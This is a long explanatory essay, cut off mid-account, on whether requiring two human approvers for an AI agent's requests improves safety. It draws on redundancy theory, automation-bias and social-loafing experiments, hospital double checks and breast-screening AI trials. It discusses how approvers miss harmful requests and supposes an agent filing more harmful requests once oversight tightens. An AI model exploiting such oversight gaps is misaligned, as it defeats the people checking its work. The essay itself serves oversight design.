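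An extra backup can add risk through common-cause failure. In an example about aircraft, Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are violent enough to destroy the other engines. If each engine fails on 1 flight in 1,000, an aircraft with one engine crashes at that same rate. With two engines, a crash almost always requires a violent failure in one of them, and the rate falls to 0.8 in 1,000. A third engine raises it to 1.2 in 1,000, because that engine can also fail violently and the aircraft hardly ever needs a second spare. Boeing used this kind of calculation when it decided to give its 777 two engines.

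An extra guard could be an insider who helps the attackers, just as an extra engine could explode. Whether an extra approver adds a similar risk depends on the approval rule. A third approver whose agreement is always required is one more obstacle for a thief, but one who joins a pool from which any two can approve gives the thief more pairs of accomplices or stolen logins to choose from. A pool of 5 contains 10 possible pairs, and a pool of 20 contains 190.

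The second mechanism is social loafing, which Sagan called shirking. He pointed out that engineers usually calculate redundancy for machine parts, which are unaware of each other, whereas people know they have a backup. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews, and Norman suspected that this was part of the reason nobody noticed the error, but one crash is not enough evidence to tell whether fewer reviewers would have done better.

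The more one approver's misses depend on the other's, the less shirking it takes to cancel the benefit of having two. If their misses are independent, each approver's miss rate would have to rise from 20% to about 45% before the pair was no better than one person working alone. With high dependence, a rise to 31% is enough. Experiments on shared checking have measured how much people's effort falls.

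The third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan applied this to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals (O-rings). The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer warned that cold might stop the first seal from closing properly. Four senior managers there had supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold disabled both seals. Other accounts of the decision emphasise pressure to launch, or a culture in which the engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe, so it is not a clear example of overcompensation.

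Engineers at the shop might likewise let an agent attempt riskier changes once two people have to approve them. With high dependence between the approvers, the second one cuts the share of harmful requests that get through from 20% to 12%. If the agent then files two-thirds more harmful requests, as many get through as when there was only one approver.

### How strong these effects are

In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) replied that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security. One reason to doubt its relevance is that a single guard often cannot do the whole job, so a second guard is not a spare the way a second engine is. This objection is weaker for approvers, since either one can refuse a request alone. Yellman also thought the pitfalls of redundancy had been overstated.

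Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other's performance but objected that nobody knew by how much. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it reaches zero with six guards. Bunn thought it more plausible that each additional guard would multiply everyone's effectiveness by some fraction, such as 0.85 or 0.95, since many sites employ large guard forces that do not appear to have collapsed. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

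| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Adding a second guard improves protection in every column, even under Sagan's assumption, and the results conflict only from the third guard onward. If approvers behave like the guards, shirking is a weak argument against requiring two approvers, though a better one against requiring five. But these figures are based on the guards' failures being otherwise independent, so every column overstates the protection if the guards tend to miss the same things.

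Bunn also described ways that adding people can make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. A larger force can also apply a two-person rule to its own critical tasks. One traitor is a serious problem for five guards facing three attackers, but probably not for twenty. But sites that expand in a hurry may overwork their guards or skimp on background checks, and Bunn cited evidence that some American plants did so after 2001. A software company that suddenly requires two approvals for everything could make the same mistake by giving approval rights to people who do not know the system.

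*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation to test which of Sagan's mechanisms could make security worse. The simulated organisation starts with 8 guards where it needs 10, and hires more whenever security seems too low. With no side effects, security climbs to the desired level and stays there.

Ghaffarzadegan then added the mechanisms one at a time. With common-cause failure, the organisation's ability to supervise its guards stayed fixed as their number grew, so more infiltrators got in. Security rose at first, then fell before it reached the target, and the organisation responded by hiring more guards. Shirking alone wasted money but did not make security fall over time. When infiltration was also possible, shirking made it worse because the organisation had to hire more people to get the same work done. Overcompensation meant that the organisation opened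 more risky facilities as it hired more guards. This did not backfire on its own either, but it left the organisation with more to lose once infiltration began.

Whether adding guards helps depends on how far shirking is assumed to reduce each guard's effectiveness. In the model, effectiveness falls to 70% when there are a fifth more guards than necessary, but never below 55%. If 10 guards are needed, adding two weakens the force to the equivalent of 8.4, while adding ten strengthens it to the equivalent of 11. Sagan assumes no such floor, so his guards end up doing nothing. Neither the model's numbers nor Sagan's came from observing guards.

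The remedy that worked in the simulation was to increase supervision as the number of guards grew. For approvers, that would mean vetting each new one and auditing a share of their decisions.

Bunn wanted to settle the question with data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites. The guards know they are in an exercise, so they may shirk less than usual, but the data would still be better than arguing from first principles. Swain and Guttmann likewise told analysts to use their formulas for dependence only when they could not measure it directly.

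A software team can measure the dependence between two approvers by planting harmful requests among its normal ones, with a safeguard that stops the planted requests from running. Suppose the team plants 100, and two engineers review all of them without seeing each other's answers. Each misses 20, including 12 that both miss. The second engineer therefore missed 60% of the requests the first missed, compared with 20% of all planted requests, and Yang and Park's formula gives a degree of dependence of (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 50%. Because the first engineer missed only 20 requests, the true figure could be anywhere from about 20% to 75%. If the engineers normally see each other's decisions, the team would also have to run the test that way, since the dependence could be higher.

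## Experiments on people checking automation, alone and in pairs

Since the 1990s psychologists have run tests much like the one with planted requests. They put people in a simulated cockpit or control room, give them a computer aid that goes wrong at chosen moments, and count the failures that people don't catch. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. An engineer at the online shop makes this error by overlooking a problem that the agent's request left out. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it. An engineer who approves the merge because the agent reported that all 12,000 pairs were duplicates makes this second error.

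### One person with a fairly reliable aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the University of Illinois at Chicago, describes an experiment in which 80 students each made eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Keeping a marker on a moving target with a joystick took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, with 100 such events in all. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to press.

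The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka had told the students that it could make both kinds of error, and that their gauges and map were always right. Even so, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, though their gauges or map showed that each was wrong, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

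The aid still improved the overall score, as a breakdown of the average number of correct responses shows.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow, so they score full marks on the third row.)

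Students using the aid gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it did not. They would have been better off without it if a mistake on the events it got wrong did more than about 1.8 times the damage of a mistake on the others. That could easily happen in practice, since the cases a machine gets wrong are often unusual.

The students who used the aid guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right about 94% of the time, and they followed it anyway. Overconfidence in the aid therefore does not explain the result, and telling approvers that an AI agent makes mistakes may not change much by itself.

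A questionnaire after the flights gives a better clue, because students who said the aid had let them off-load responsibility had made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and commission errors (0.66). They may just have been describing what they had done, so the direction of cause is uncertain. The aid did not make the task feel easier, and its users steered no better than the others.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that automation bias can erode a person's meaningful control over an AI system. The students in Skitka's experiment had what a human in the loop needs, including accurate instruments and the power to ignore the machine, but they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions.

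### Adding a second crew member

Earlier psychology research suggested that adding a second person could either help or hurt performance. People often do better at simple, familiar tasks when others are present, an effect called social facilitation. But they also loaf, putting in less effort when they work in a group. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen.

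Skitka's next experiment used the same flight simulation with 144 students, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. Each flew four flights with the aid and again had six chances to make each kind of error. In a pair, the "pilot" steered and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" had to help watch for events and work through a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

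An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (*Automation bias and errors*, 2000) found that pairs did no better than individuals. Across individuals and pairs, crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six.

Two-person crews did much worse than they would have if their members had missed events independently. Someone who misses an average of 1.85 events out of six misses 31% of them, and two such people working independently would both miss about 10%, or 0.6 of an event. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment would almost certainly have detected an improvement that large, but it could easily have failed to detect an improvement of half an error. "No better" is therefore too strong if it means exactly equal.

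The setup also made it hard for the second person to help. The co-pilot had arithmetic to do and could not press any controls, so a co-pilot who noticed a problem had to tell the pilot, who was busy steering. The equivalent in the shop would be a second engineer who reads requests between other jobs and has no button to refuse them.

Skitka also tried three kinds of training. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against their instruments, and others learned that they had to. A third group also had to check, and was taught about omission and commission errors, including how people come to make them and how to avoid them.

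| Training | Commission errors out of 6 |
|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 |
| Explanation of the errors, and "you must verify" | 2.59 |

The order to verify made no statistically significant difference. Students who heard the explanation followed significantly fewer wrong instructions, but they still followed more than 40% of them. For half of the crews, the aid also displayed the word "Verify" next to every instruction, which had no detectable effect.

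None of the training reduced omission errors. One likely reason is that a wrong instruction prompts people to look at the gauges, but nothing prompts them when the aid fails to announce an event. To catch an omission, they have to keep checking unprompted, which is the work they expected the aid to take over. Similarly, an approval screen can remind an engineer to check the figures in a request, but it cannot remind them of a consequence that nobody has listed.

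NASA's Ames Research Center ran a companion study with two-person crews of professional pilots rather than students, which Mosier and colleagues published in 2001. According to Skitka, automation bias persisted there too, so professional training and a colleague did not eliminate it. Because the study had no group of pilots flying alone, it could not show whether having a colleague reduced the bias.

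### One score for the team or one for each person

Skitka's experiment counted errors, so it could not show whether people in pairs tried less hard than people working alone, or tried as hard and failed together. The two problems need different remedies. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured effort directly by recording every check each person made.

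Thirty-six participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, which took mental arithmetic, and changed the coolant in two vessels by opening valves in the right order. They also supervised an automatic controller, which reported the state of a reaction chamber and what it was about to do. To check a report, a participant had to click on two readings and compare them with it. The controller gave 144 reports and never made a mistake, although the participants believed it might.

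Some participants were responsible for all of this alone. Others shared the supervision with a partner, who worked at another desk behind a partition. Partners could not talk or see each other's checks, and the experimenters told them that only the team's performance would count.

On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports, and people with a partner each checked 85. Pairs covered 125 reports between them, counting any that at least one partner fully checked. This was 13 more than a person working alone, for twice the labour, and the difference was too small to rule out chance in an experiment of this size.

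Together, the partners checked 125 reports, slightly more than the 119 or so expected if each had chosen 85 independently, so they were not both neglecting the same ones. Pairing helped less than it could have because each person checked fewer reports than people working alone did. At the solo rate, the two would have covered about 137. In the dependence formulas, this corresponds to a higher miss rate for each partner and a degree of dependence around zero.

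The gap also widened as the session went on, with people working alone checking slightly more and people with partners slightly less. Pairs had a clear lead for about the first eight minutes, but the lead then almost disappeared.

Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, then tested a remedy in two experiments. The mix of tasks was similar, but this time the automation sometimes failed. Some participants worked alone. Others shared the monitoring with a partner and expected only the team's result to count. A third group also shared the monitoring, but each member expected feedback on their own performance afterwards.

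Partners who expected feedback only on the team's result made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Their combined result was no better than one person's. Partners who expected individual feedback checked about as often as people working alone and found about as many failures, so as a pair they again did better than one person. Nobody received feedback until the experiment was over, so expecting individual feedback was enough to keep partners checking.

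If the partners' misses are independent, a 25% drop cancels the whole benefit of a second person only when a person alone finds about 89% of the failures. Below that level, a pair who did no better than one person must also have tended to miss the same failures.

These results begin to answer Bunn's question of how much guards slacken when they work with others. In both Berlin studies, people working in pairs did about 75% as much checking as people working alone, a bigger drop than Sagan (to 80%) or Bunn (to 85% or 95%) had assumed a second guard would cause. At that rate, two guards who would each be 75% effective alone would together stop 81% of attacks, a gain of only six percentage points for a second salary. The participants were students clicking on readings, so the results may not apply to armed guards, and nobody has measured the effect of adding a third or fourth person.

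Most approvals happen one after the other, and people loaf then too. Cymek and Manzey (2022) had two people check the quality of chemical products in turn. When the first made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often, and so missed more of the remaining defects than someone checking alone. Checking less is reasonable for the second person, because more checking will probably find nothing.

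### Inspecting after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the first inspector with a robot and asked students to find scratches, cracked components and bad soldering in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Each picture was blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each board the student examined and for how long.

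Before starting, every student watched a robotic arm named Panda pass a camera over some boards. The 22 students in one group then inspected their boards alone, believing that Panda was working on a different set. The other 20 received boards that Panda had supposedly already checked, with red marks on the defects. Panda's inspection was fake, and the experimenters had made the marks. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but five defects in the last quarter were left unmarked.

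Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3.

Yet the groups looked the same on every measure of effort. Both uncovered about nine-tenths of each board, spent about the same time on it, and said afterwards that they had worked hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues suspect that students working after the robot moved the square over the board as before but thought less about what it showed. They point to two earlier findings of this kind. Manzey and colleagues (2012) saw people open the information that exposed an aid's error and still not notice the error. Sarter and colleagues (2007) found that most pilots in their study looked at the autopilot's mode display without realising that the mode was wrong for that stage of the flight.

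If this explanation is right, managers can't reliably judge reviewers by time spent or pages opened. Those figures would not have distinguished the two groups of students, who could be told apart only by their results on the defects that nobody had marked.

The evidence for the difference is not strong, though. It comes from 42 students and five defects each. The reported p-value of 0.029 is for a one-sided test, which can detect only a difference in the expected direction, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), people put cotton balls into gift bags alone, with a human partner or with a robot. They filled as many bags with either partner as alone, although those with the robot tended to report making less effort.

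It is also debatable whether the students were loafing. Cymek and colleagues call it social loafing because the students shared a task with a partner. Automation bias would produce the same result, since the students had watched a machine get everything right for about an hour and then trusted it when it marked nothing. Separating the two explanations would have required a group who got the same marks from a human inspector. The distinction may not matter much to someone designing an approval process, except that telling each person their own score is a tested remedy for loafing between people but has not been tested in this setting.

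Students and the robot together still seem to have found more defects than students alone, who found 80%. The robot's marks covered 91 of the 96 defects, and if the students left those marks in place and added 3.3 more, the combination found 98%. The loss is only relative to what someone inspecting the boards afresh would have added to the robot's marks.

### When a second person helps

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research outside healthcare in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*. They found only nine studies, from aviation, chemical manufacturing and laboratory tasks such as proofreading. Two people were no better than one at detecting errors in any of them. The aviation and chemical studies probably overlap with those described above, since few other researchers have worked on the question.

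That conclusion is too pessimistic. Small experiments often miss moderate benefits, and Skitka's may have done so. Cymek's pairs did have an advantage when each person expected to hear their own result.

The best-supported explanation for why some pairs do better than others is that each person's results are visible, because Cymek varied the feedback people expected and kept the task the same. Signing one's name to an approval is probably not enough to have this effect. GitHub records who approved each change, but approvers get no feedback from that record if their misses are never discovered. Planted requests would provide that feedback, and so would tracing each later failure to the people who approved the change.

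It also matters whether the two people work from separate information. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Both groups did better at matching one item against another than at tasks that called for analysis, and interruptions made no measurable difference. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind of double check is better than a single check.

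The circuit-board experiment suggests the same conclusion. Students who saw unmarked boards checked them independently, while those who saw the robot's marks were primed by them. A company could get the benefits of both methods by having the inspector check each board unmarked and then look at the robot's marks, though this would take more time per board.

But keeping people apart does not stop them loafing. Partners in the chemical plant experiment sat behind partitions and could not see each other's checks. They still checked a quarter less than people working alone, simply because they knew they had a partner. Independence keeps one person's answer from misleading the other, but reducing loafing takes individual feedback, which gives each person a reason to check.

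The evidence that workload contributes is more circumstantial. Skitka's co-pilots had sums to do, and the people running the chemical plant had to handle coolant and orders, so they may have failed partly because they had too little attention left for monitoring. None of these studies compared busy pairs with idle ones. The circuit-board inspectors had no other task and could take as long as they liked, but they still missed more defects when they inspected after the robot than when they worked alone. Spare time is probably necessary for a good check but not sufficient.

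*Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people reviewing labels that an AI system had suggested, and found that they corrected the AI less often when a correction took extra effort. Many approval screens have this flaw, since approving takes one click while refusing means writing an explanation and perhaps arguing with a colleague.

### Students, short sessions and real work

Almost everyone in these experiments was a student, working for course credit or a few euros on a task they had learned that day. Their careers were not at stake, and they did not know what a real cockpit or plant looks like when something is wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this matters a good deal. Among the studies it covers, nine found automation bias and four did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing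 quickly, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, as they did in all four studies that found none.

So the figure of nearly four wrong instructions in six is probably too high for a skilled engineer reviewing changes to a familiar system. But the pilots in the companion study still showed automation bias, which is a reason not to expect a figure of zero.

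Short sessions probably bias the results in the other direction. Forty-eight minutes, or even the hour and a half of the circuit-board task, cannot reproduce a year of night shifts. People in a laboratory also know they are being studied, which makes them less likely to slack. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Onnasch, the senior author of the circuit-board study, warned that the loss of motivation tends to be much greater in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. The widening gap in the chemical plant fits that prediction, but 48 minutes of data cannot show whether the gap would keep widening or level off.

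Failures were also far more common in these experiments than in most working systems. Skitka's aid went wrong on 12 of every 100 events, and the robot's marks were missing from 5 of 96 defects. An engineer at work might approve thousands of sound requests between two harmful ones. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, so if everyone on a team sees equally few harmful requests, they may all become worse at spotting them.

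The ideal experiment would have professionals spend weeks reviewing work from an automated system they use in their jobs. Some would work alone, some in pairs with a team score, and some in pairs with individual scores. The 2025 studies did not do this. McMullan and colleagues' rail experiment had no solo checkers, and *Bias in the Loop* did not test pairs. Cymek's finding about individual feedback, the most useful for designing an approval process, therefore still rests on two laboratory experiments from 2018.

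## Double checks in hospitals, breast screening and banks

Hospitals, breast screening programmes and banks have long required a second professional to check certain work as part of the job. The errors they look for come from different sources. On a hospital ward, a nurse may misread a prescription or type the wrong rate into a pump. In breast screening, a cancer can be missed by a radiologist or by the AI systems that some programmes now use. In two costly or embarrassing cases at Citibank, the software carried out people's mistaken instructions, but its screens had made the mistakes easy to make and hard to notice.

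### Medication on the wards

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a high-risk drug before the first nurse gives it. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription, works out the dose and examines the syringe without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse might hold up the syringe, say that it contains 3 ml of morphine, and ask a colleague to confirm.

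Koyama and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double checks reduce errors. They rated only three as good quality. One of these linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no significant link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the procedure. Of all 13 studies, none measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

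The largest trial in the review covered 129,234 doses on three Australian wards for elderly patients. Errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse to 2.12 with two, or about one fewer error for every 1,160 doses. The trial relied partly on nurses to report their own mistakes, so it probably missed many.

Direct observation finds far more errors. In 2016, seven trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. Any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing, counted as an error.

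Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made an independent check of 36 (1.0%) and a primed check of 3,296 (92.5%). The other 231 (6.5%) had an incomplete check or none. The table shows the number of errors per 100 doses, with incomplete checks counted as no check.

| Hospital policy | With a second check | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Check required (3,563 doses) | 72 | 71 |
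| Check optional (1,577 doses) | 29 | 37 |

Where policy required the check, it made no detectable difference. After adjustment for differences in nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. So few doses went unchecked that a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. The result also applies almost entirely to primed checks, because there were only 36 independent checks, too few to analyse.

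Where the check was optional, nurses asked for one on about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower on those doses. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which suggests that they often asked because they were unsure. A nurse with a specific doubt can tell a colleague what to look at. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they were not doing two tasks at once, so the lower odds may partly reflect differences of this kind that the adjustment did not remove.

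Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time the first nurse spent finding someone. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day, or A$2.7 million a year.

The Sydney policy explicitly told nurses not to share details of the drug before or during the check, and it included a flow chart of who should do what. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, lists obstacles on hospital wards: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the check is unnecessary. It also warns that a completed form does not mean that the second nurse checked independently. In a British children's hospital, nurses double-checked most steps at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation, where a second person working alone would have most to add, only 30% of the time.

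Independent checks look better in simulations. Douglass and colleagues (2018), whose trial was another of the three good studies in Koyama's review, gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated patient and planted two errors. When the drug required a double check, 33% of pairs noticed a wrong dose and all noticed a wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% when it required only a single check. In the trial, independent checks exposed both errors more often than primed ones. However, the single-check and double-check groups handled different drugs, and nurses may be more careful with insulin than with a sedative whatever the policy.

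The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit organisation, recommends that hospitals use independent checks, but selectively. In ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, it supports the checks with a 2001 study in which researchers planted errors in medication carts and pharmacy orders. Independent checkers found 95% of the errors, regardless of their workload or time on shift.

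Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, report that a children's intensive care unit stopped requiring double checks except for chemotherapy and intravenous feeding. They examined 37,968 doses over 40 months and found no difference in error rates or harm. If the old checks were mostly primed, as in Sydney, dropping them may have removed very little protection. The finding does not show that a truly independent check would be useless.

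### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug at the rate a nurse has programmed. If someone mistakenly enters 100 ml an hour instead of 10, the pump works correctly but delivers the drug ten times too fast. The wrong rate appears on the pump's display, so a second nurse who checks only the prescription and the bag will miss it.

Some nurses interviewed for *How external and internal resources influence user action*, a study of how nurses use these devices, said the second check did not always cover the values in the pump. An oncology nurse said two people were supposed to set the machine together, but "We don't always do that, you're so busy".

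*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* studied teams treating a simulated child in an emergency. Before the double check, the teams made 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that a checker could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses checked the step that was wrong but did not recognise the mistake. In the other 15, the check evidently did not include that step. Even allowing for chance, the true catch rate in these conditions is unlikely to be above about 10%.

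The teams programmed the pumps after that check. They made 17 errors in calculating infusion rates or programming pumps, and 14 of them had major consequences. Together they accounted for 23% of all clinically severe errors, so a double check that ends before someone programs the pump leaves out one of the most dangerous steps.

A better checklist helps with some errors but not others. White and colleagues (2010) had nurses check chemotherapy pumps in a realistic simulation, using either an old checklist or a new one with more specific items. The new list raised the share of errors they caught from 38% to 55%. The biggest gain was for drugs about to go to the wrong patient. ECRI reports that nurses caught 15% of these errors without a prompt to verify the patient's identity and 80% with one. But the two lists did not differ significantly in how many pump programming errors nurses caught,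 according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*.

One possible reason is that the identity prompt sent nurses to a source of information they would otherwise have skipped. A nurse checking a pump is already looking at the display, so a reminder to look adds little. The nurse still has to work out the correct rate to notice that the displayed one is wrong.

### Two radiologists and an arbitrator

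In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists examine every mammogram (breast X-ray), and each decides whether the woman needs further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German version, in which the two readings are independent. If the radiologists disagree, the case may go to a consensus conference, where they discuss it with colleagues, or to arbitration, where another radiologist decides.

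*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* analysed 257,671 Danish mammograms and counted cancers that doctors confirmed within two years. The first reader alone found 63.7% of these cancers. Two readers with arbitration found 73.9%, so the second reading and arbitration together caught about 28% of the cancers the first reader missed.

An equally good and fully independent second reader would have recovered about 64%. Applying Yang and Park's formula for dependence to these figures gives about 56%, a little above THERP's level for high dependence. Radiologists who do not see each other's answers still miss many of the same cancers, because some tumours are faint and others are not yet visible at the time of the mammogram. Arbitrators may also have dismissed some cancers that the second reader spotted.

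Adding a second reader did not increase false alarms. The first reader correctly cleared 97.8% of women without cancer, and the pair with arbitration cleared 97.9%. If either radiologist could have recalled a woman without further discussion, more healthy women would probably have been recalled. With arbitration, a disagreement leads to a closer look rather than an automatic recall. Most software approval systems have no comparable step.

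### The Swedish trial of AI-supported reading

Double reading is a lot of work for radiologists, who are in short supply in many countries, and most of the mammograms they read show no sign of cancer. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could take over part of this work by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI system scored each examination for risk and sent those with low or intermediate scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. It also gave the radiologists decision support while they read. In January 2026, ecancer reported interim results showing a 44% cut in reading workload. Removing every second reading would have cut the workload by about half, so nearly nine in ten examinations must have had only one human reader.

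The AI therefore replaced the second radiologist for most women, but a radiologist still examined every mammogram, and people still decided whom to recall.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported the final results in January. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

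The 80.5% is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Suppose standard reading finds 74 of 100 cancers and the other 26 appear before the next screening. To match the trial's figures, AI-supported screening of a similar group would find about 95 cancers, and about 23 would appear later. It would find about 21 more cancers at screening, but only about 3 fewer would appear before the next one.

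Some of the other 18 would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may help the patient. Others might never have caused harm. The trial is strong evidence that one radiologist with this AI can do at least as well as two without it, but weaker evidence on how many more dangerous cancers the arrangement finds.

It also cannot show whether radiologists did better because the AI directed a second reader to the riskiest cases, because it pointed them to suspicious areas, or both. The decision support primed their readings, in the sense used for nurses, yet performance improved. Unlike a nurse repeating a colleague's account of a syringe, the AI had examined the image itself and could contribute something the radiologist had not seen.

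In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its score passed a set threshold, the case went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Three readings did better than the conventional two. This design takes more human time than MASAI's, but a wrong result from the AI cannot influence either radiologist's first judgment.

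An AI reader also raises false alarms. In a 2026 study of 115,973 women's examinations, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI would have found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.5 for the first human reader, but it would also have recalled 6.5% of women instead of 5.5%. Before any arbitration, that is about 2 more cancers found and 10 more women recalled per 1,000.

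### When the AI gives false reassurance

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a less encouraging result. Radiologists assessed 758 examinations with and without AI decision support, using double reading and a consensus discussion both times. Half of the examinations came from women with cancer. All had already been through ordinary screening, so the results can be compared with the original screening results.

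| | Cancers found (of 379) | Healthy women cleared (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 (61%) | 373 (98%) |
| Study, without AI | 307 (81%) | 255 (67%) |
| Study, with AI | 284 (75%) | 326 (86%) |

With AI support, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found without it. The AI was set to perform about as well as radiologists do in ordinary screening, where they missed 39% of these cancers, so it probably gave many of them low scores. Such scores wrongly suggest that there is nothing to see, and they seem to have led radiologists to dismiss some cancers, even with two readers and a consensus discussion. Some of the 39 may have been missed for other reasons, since radiologists do not always read the same image the same way twice.

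But the AI also led the radiologists to clear 71 more healthy women. In a real screening programme, where only a few women in every thousand have cancer, that change could matter more than the overall drop of 23 in cancers detected in the study.

The first two rows of the table are relevant to planting harmful requests as a test of approvers. Without AI, radiologists in the study found many more of the cancers than the original screening had, apparently because half of the images contained cancer, which made them suspicious of everything. They also raised far more false alarms. A software team that plants too many harmful requests would make its approvers unusually suspicious too, and would overestimate their usual catch rate.

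The findings of MASAI and this reader study are compatible. MASAI measured the net effect of the whole arrangement in ordinary screening, with the AI choosing which cases needed a second reader, and found that it was good. The reader study shows that within such an arrangement, some people abandon a correct judgment when the AI disagrees. A programme can therefore find more cancers overall while missing some that its radiologists would have found alone.

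### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders on a loan it administered for the cosmetics company Revlon. Instead it sent them nearly $900 million, enough to pay off the loan, and most of it was the bank's own money. Three people had approved the transaction. A federal court in New York explained how this happened in a February 2021 opinion.

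Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no straightforward way to make the payment the bank wanted. Staff had to enter it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal (the sum originally lent) to an internal "wash account" to keep it in the bank. The bank's manual told them to do this by ticking three boxes, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal", and entering the wash account's number beside each. The contractor who entered the payment filled in only the "principal" box.

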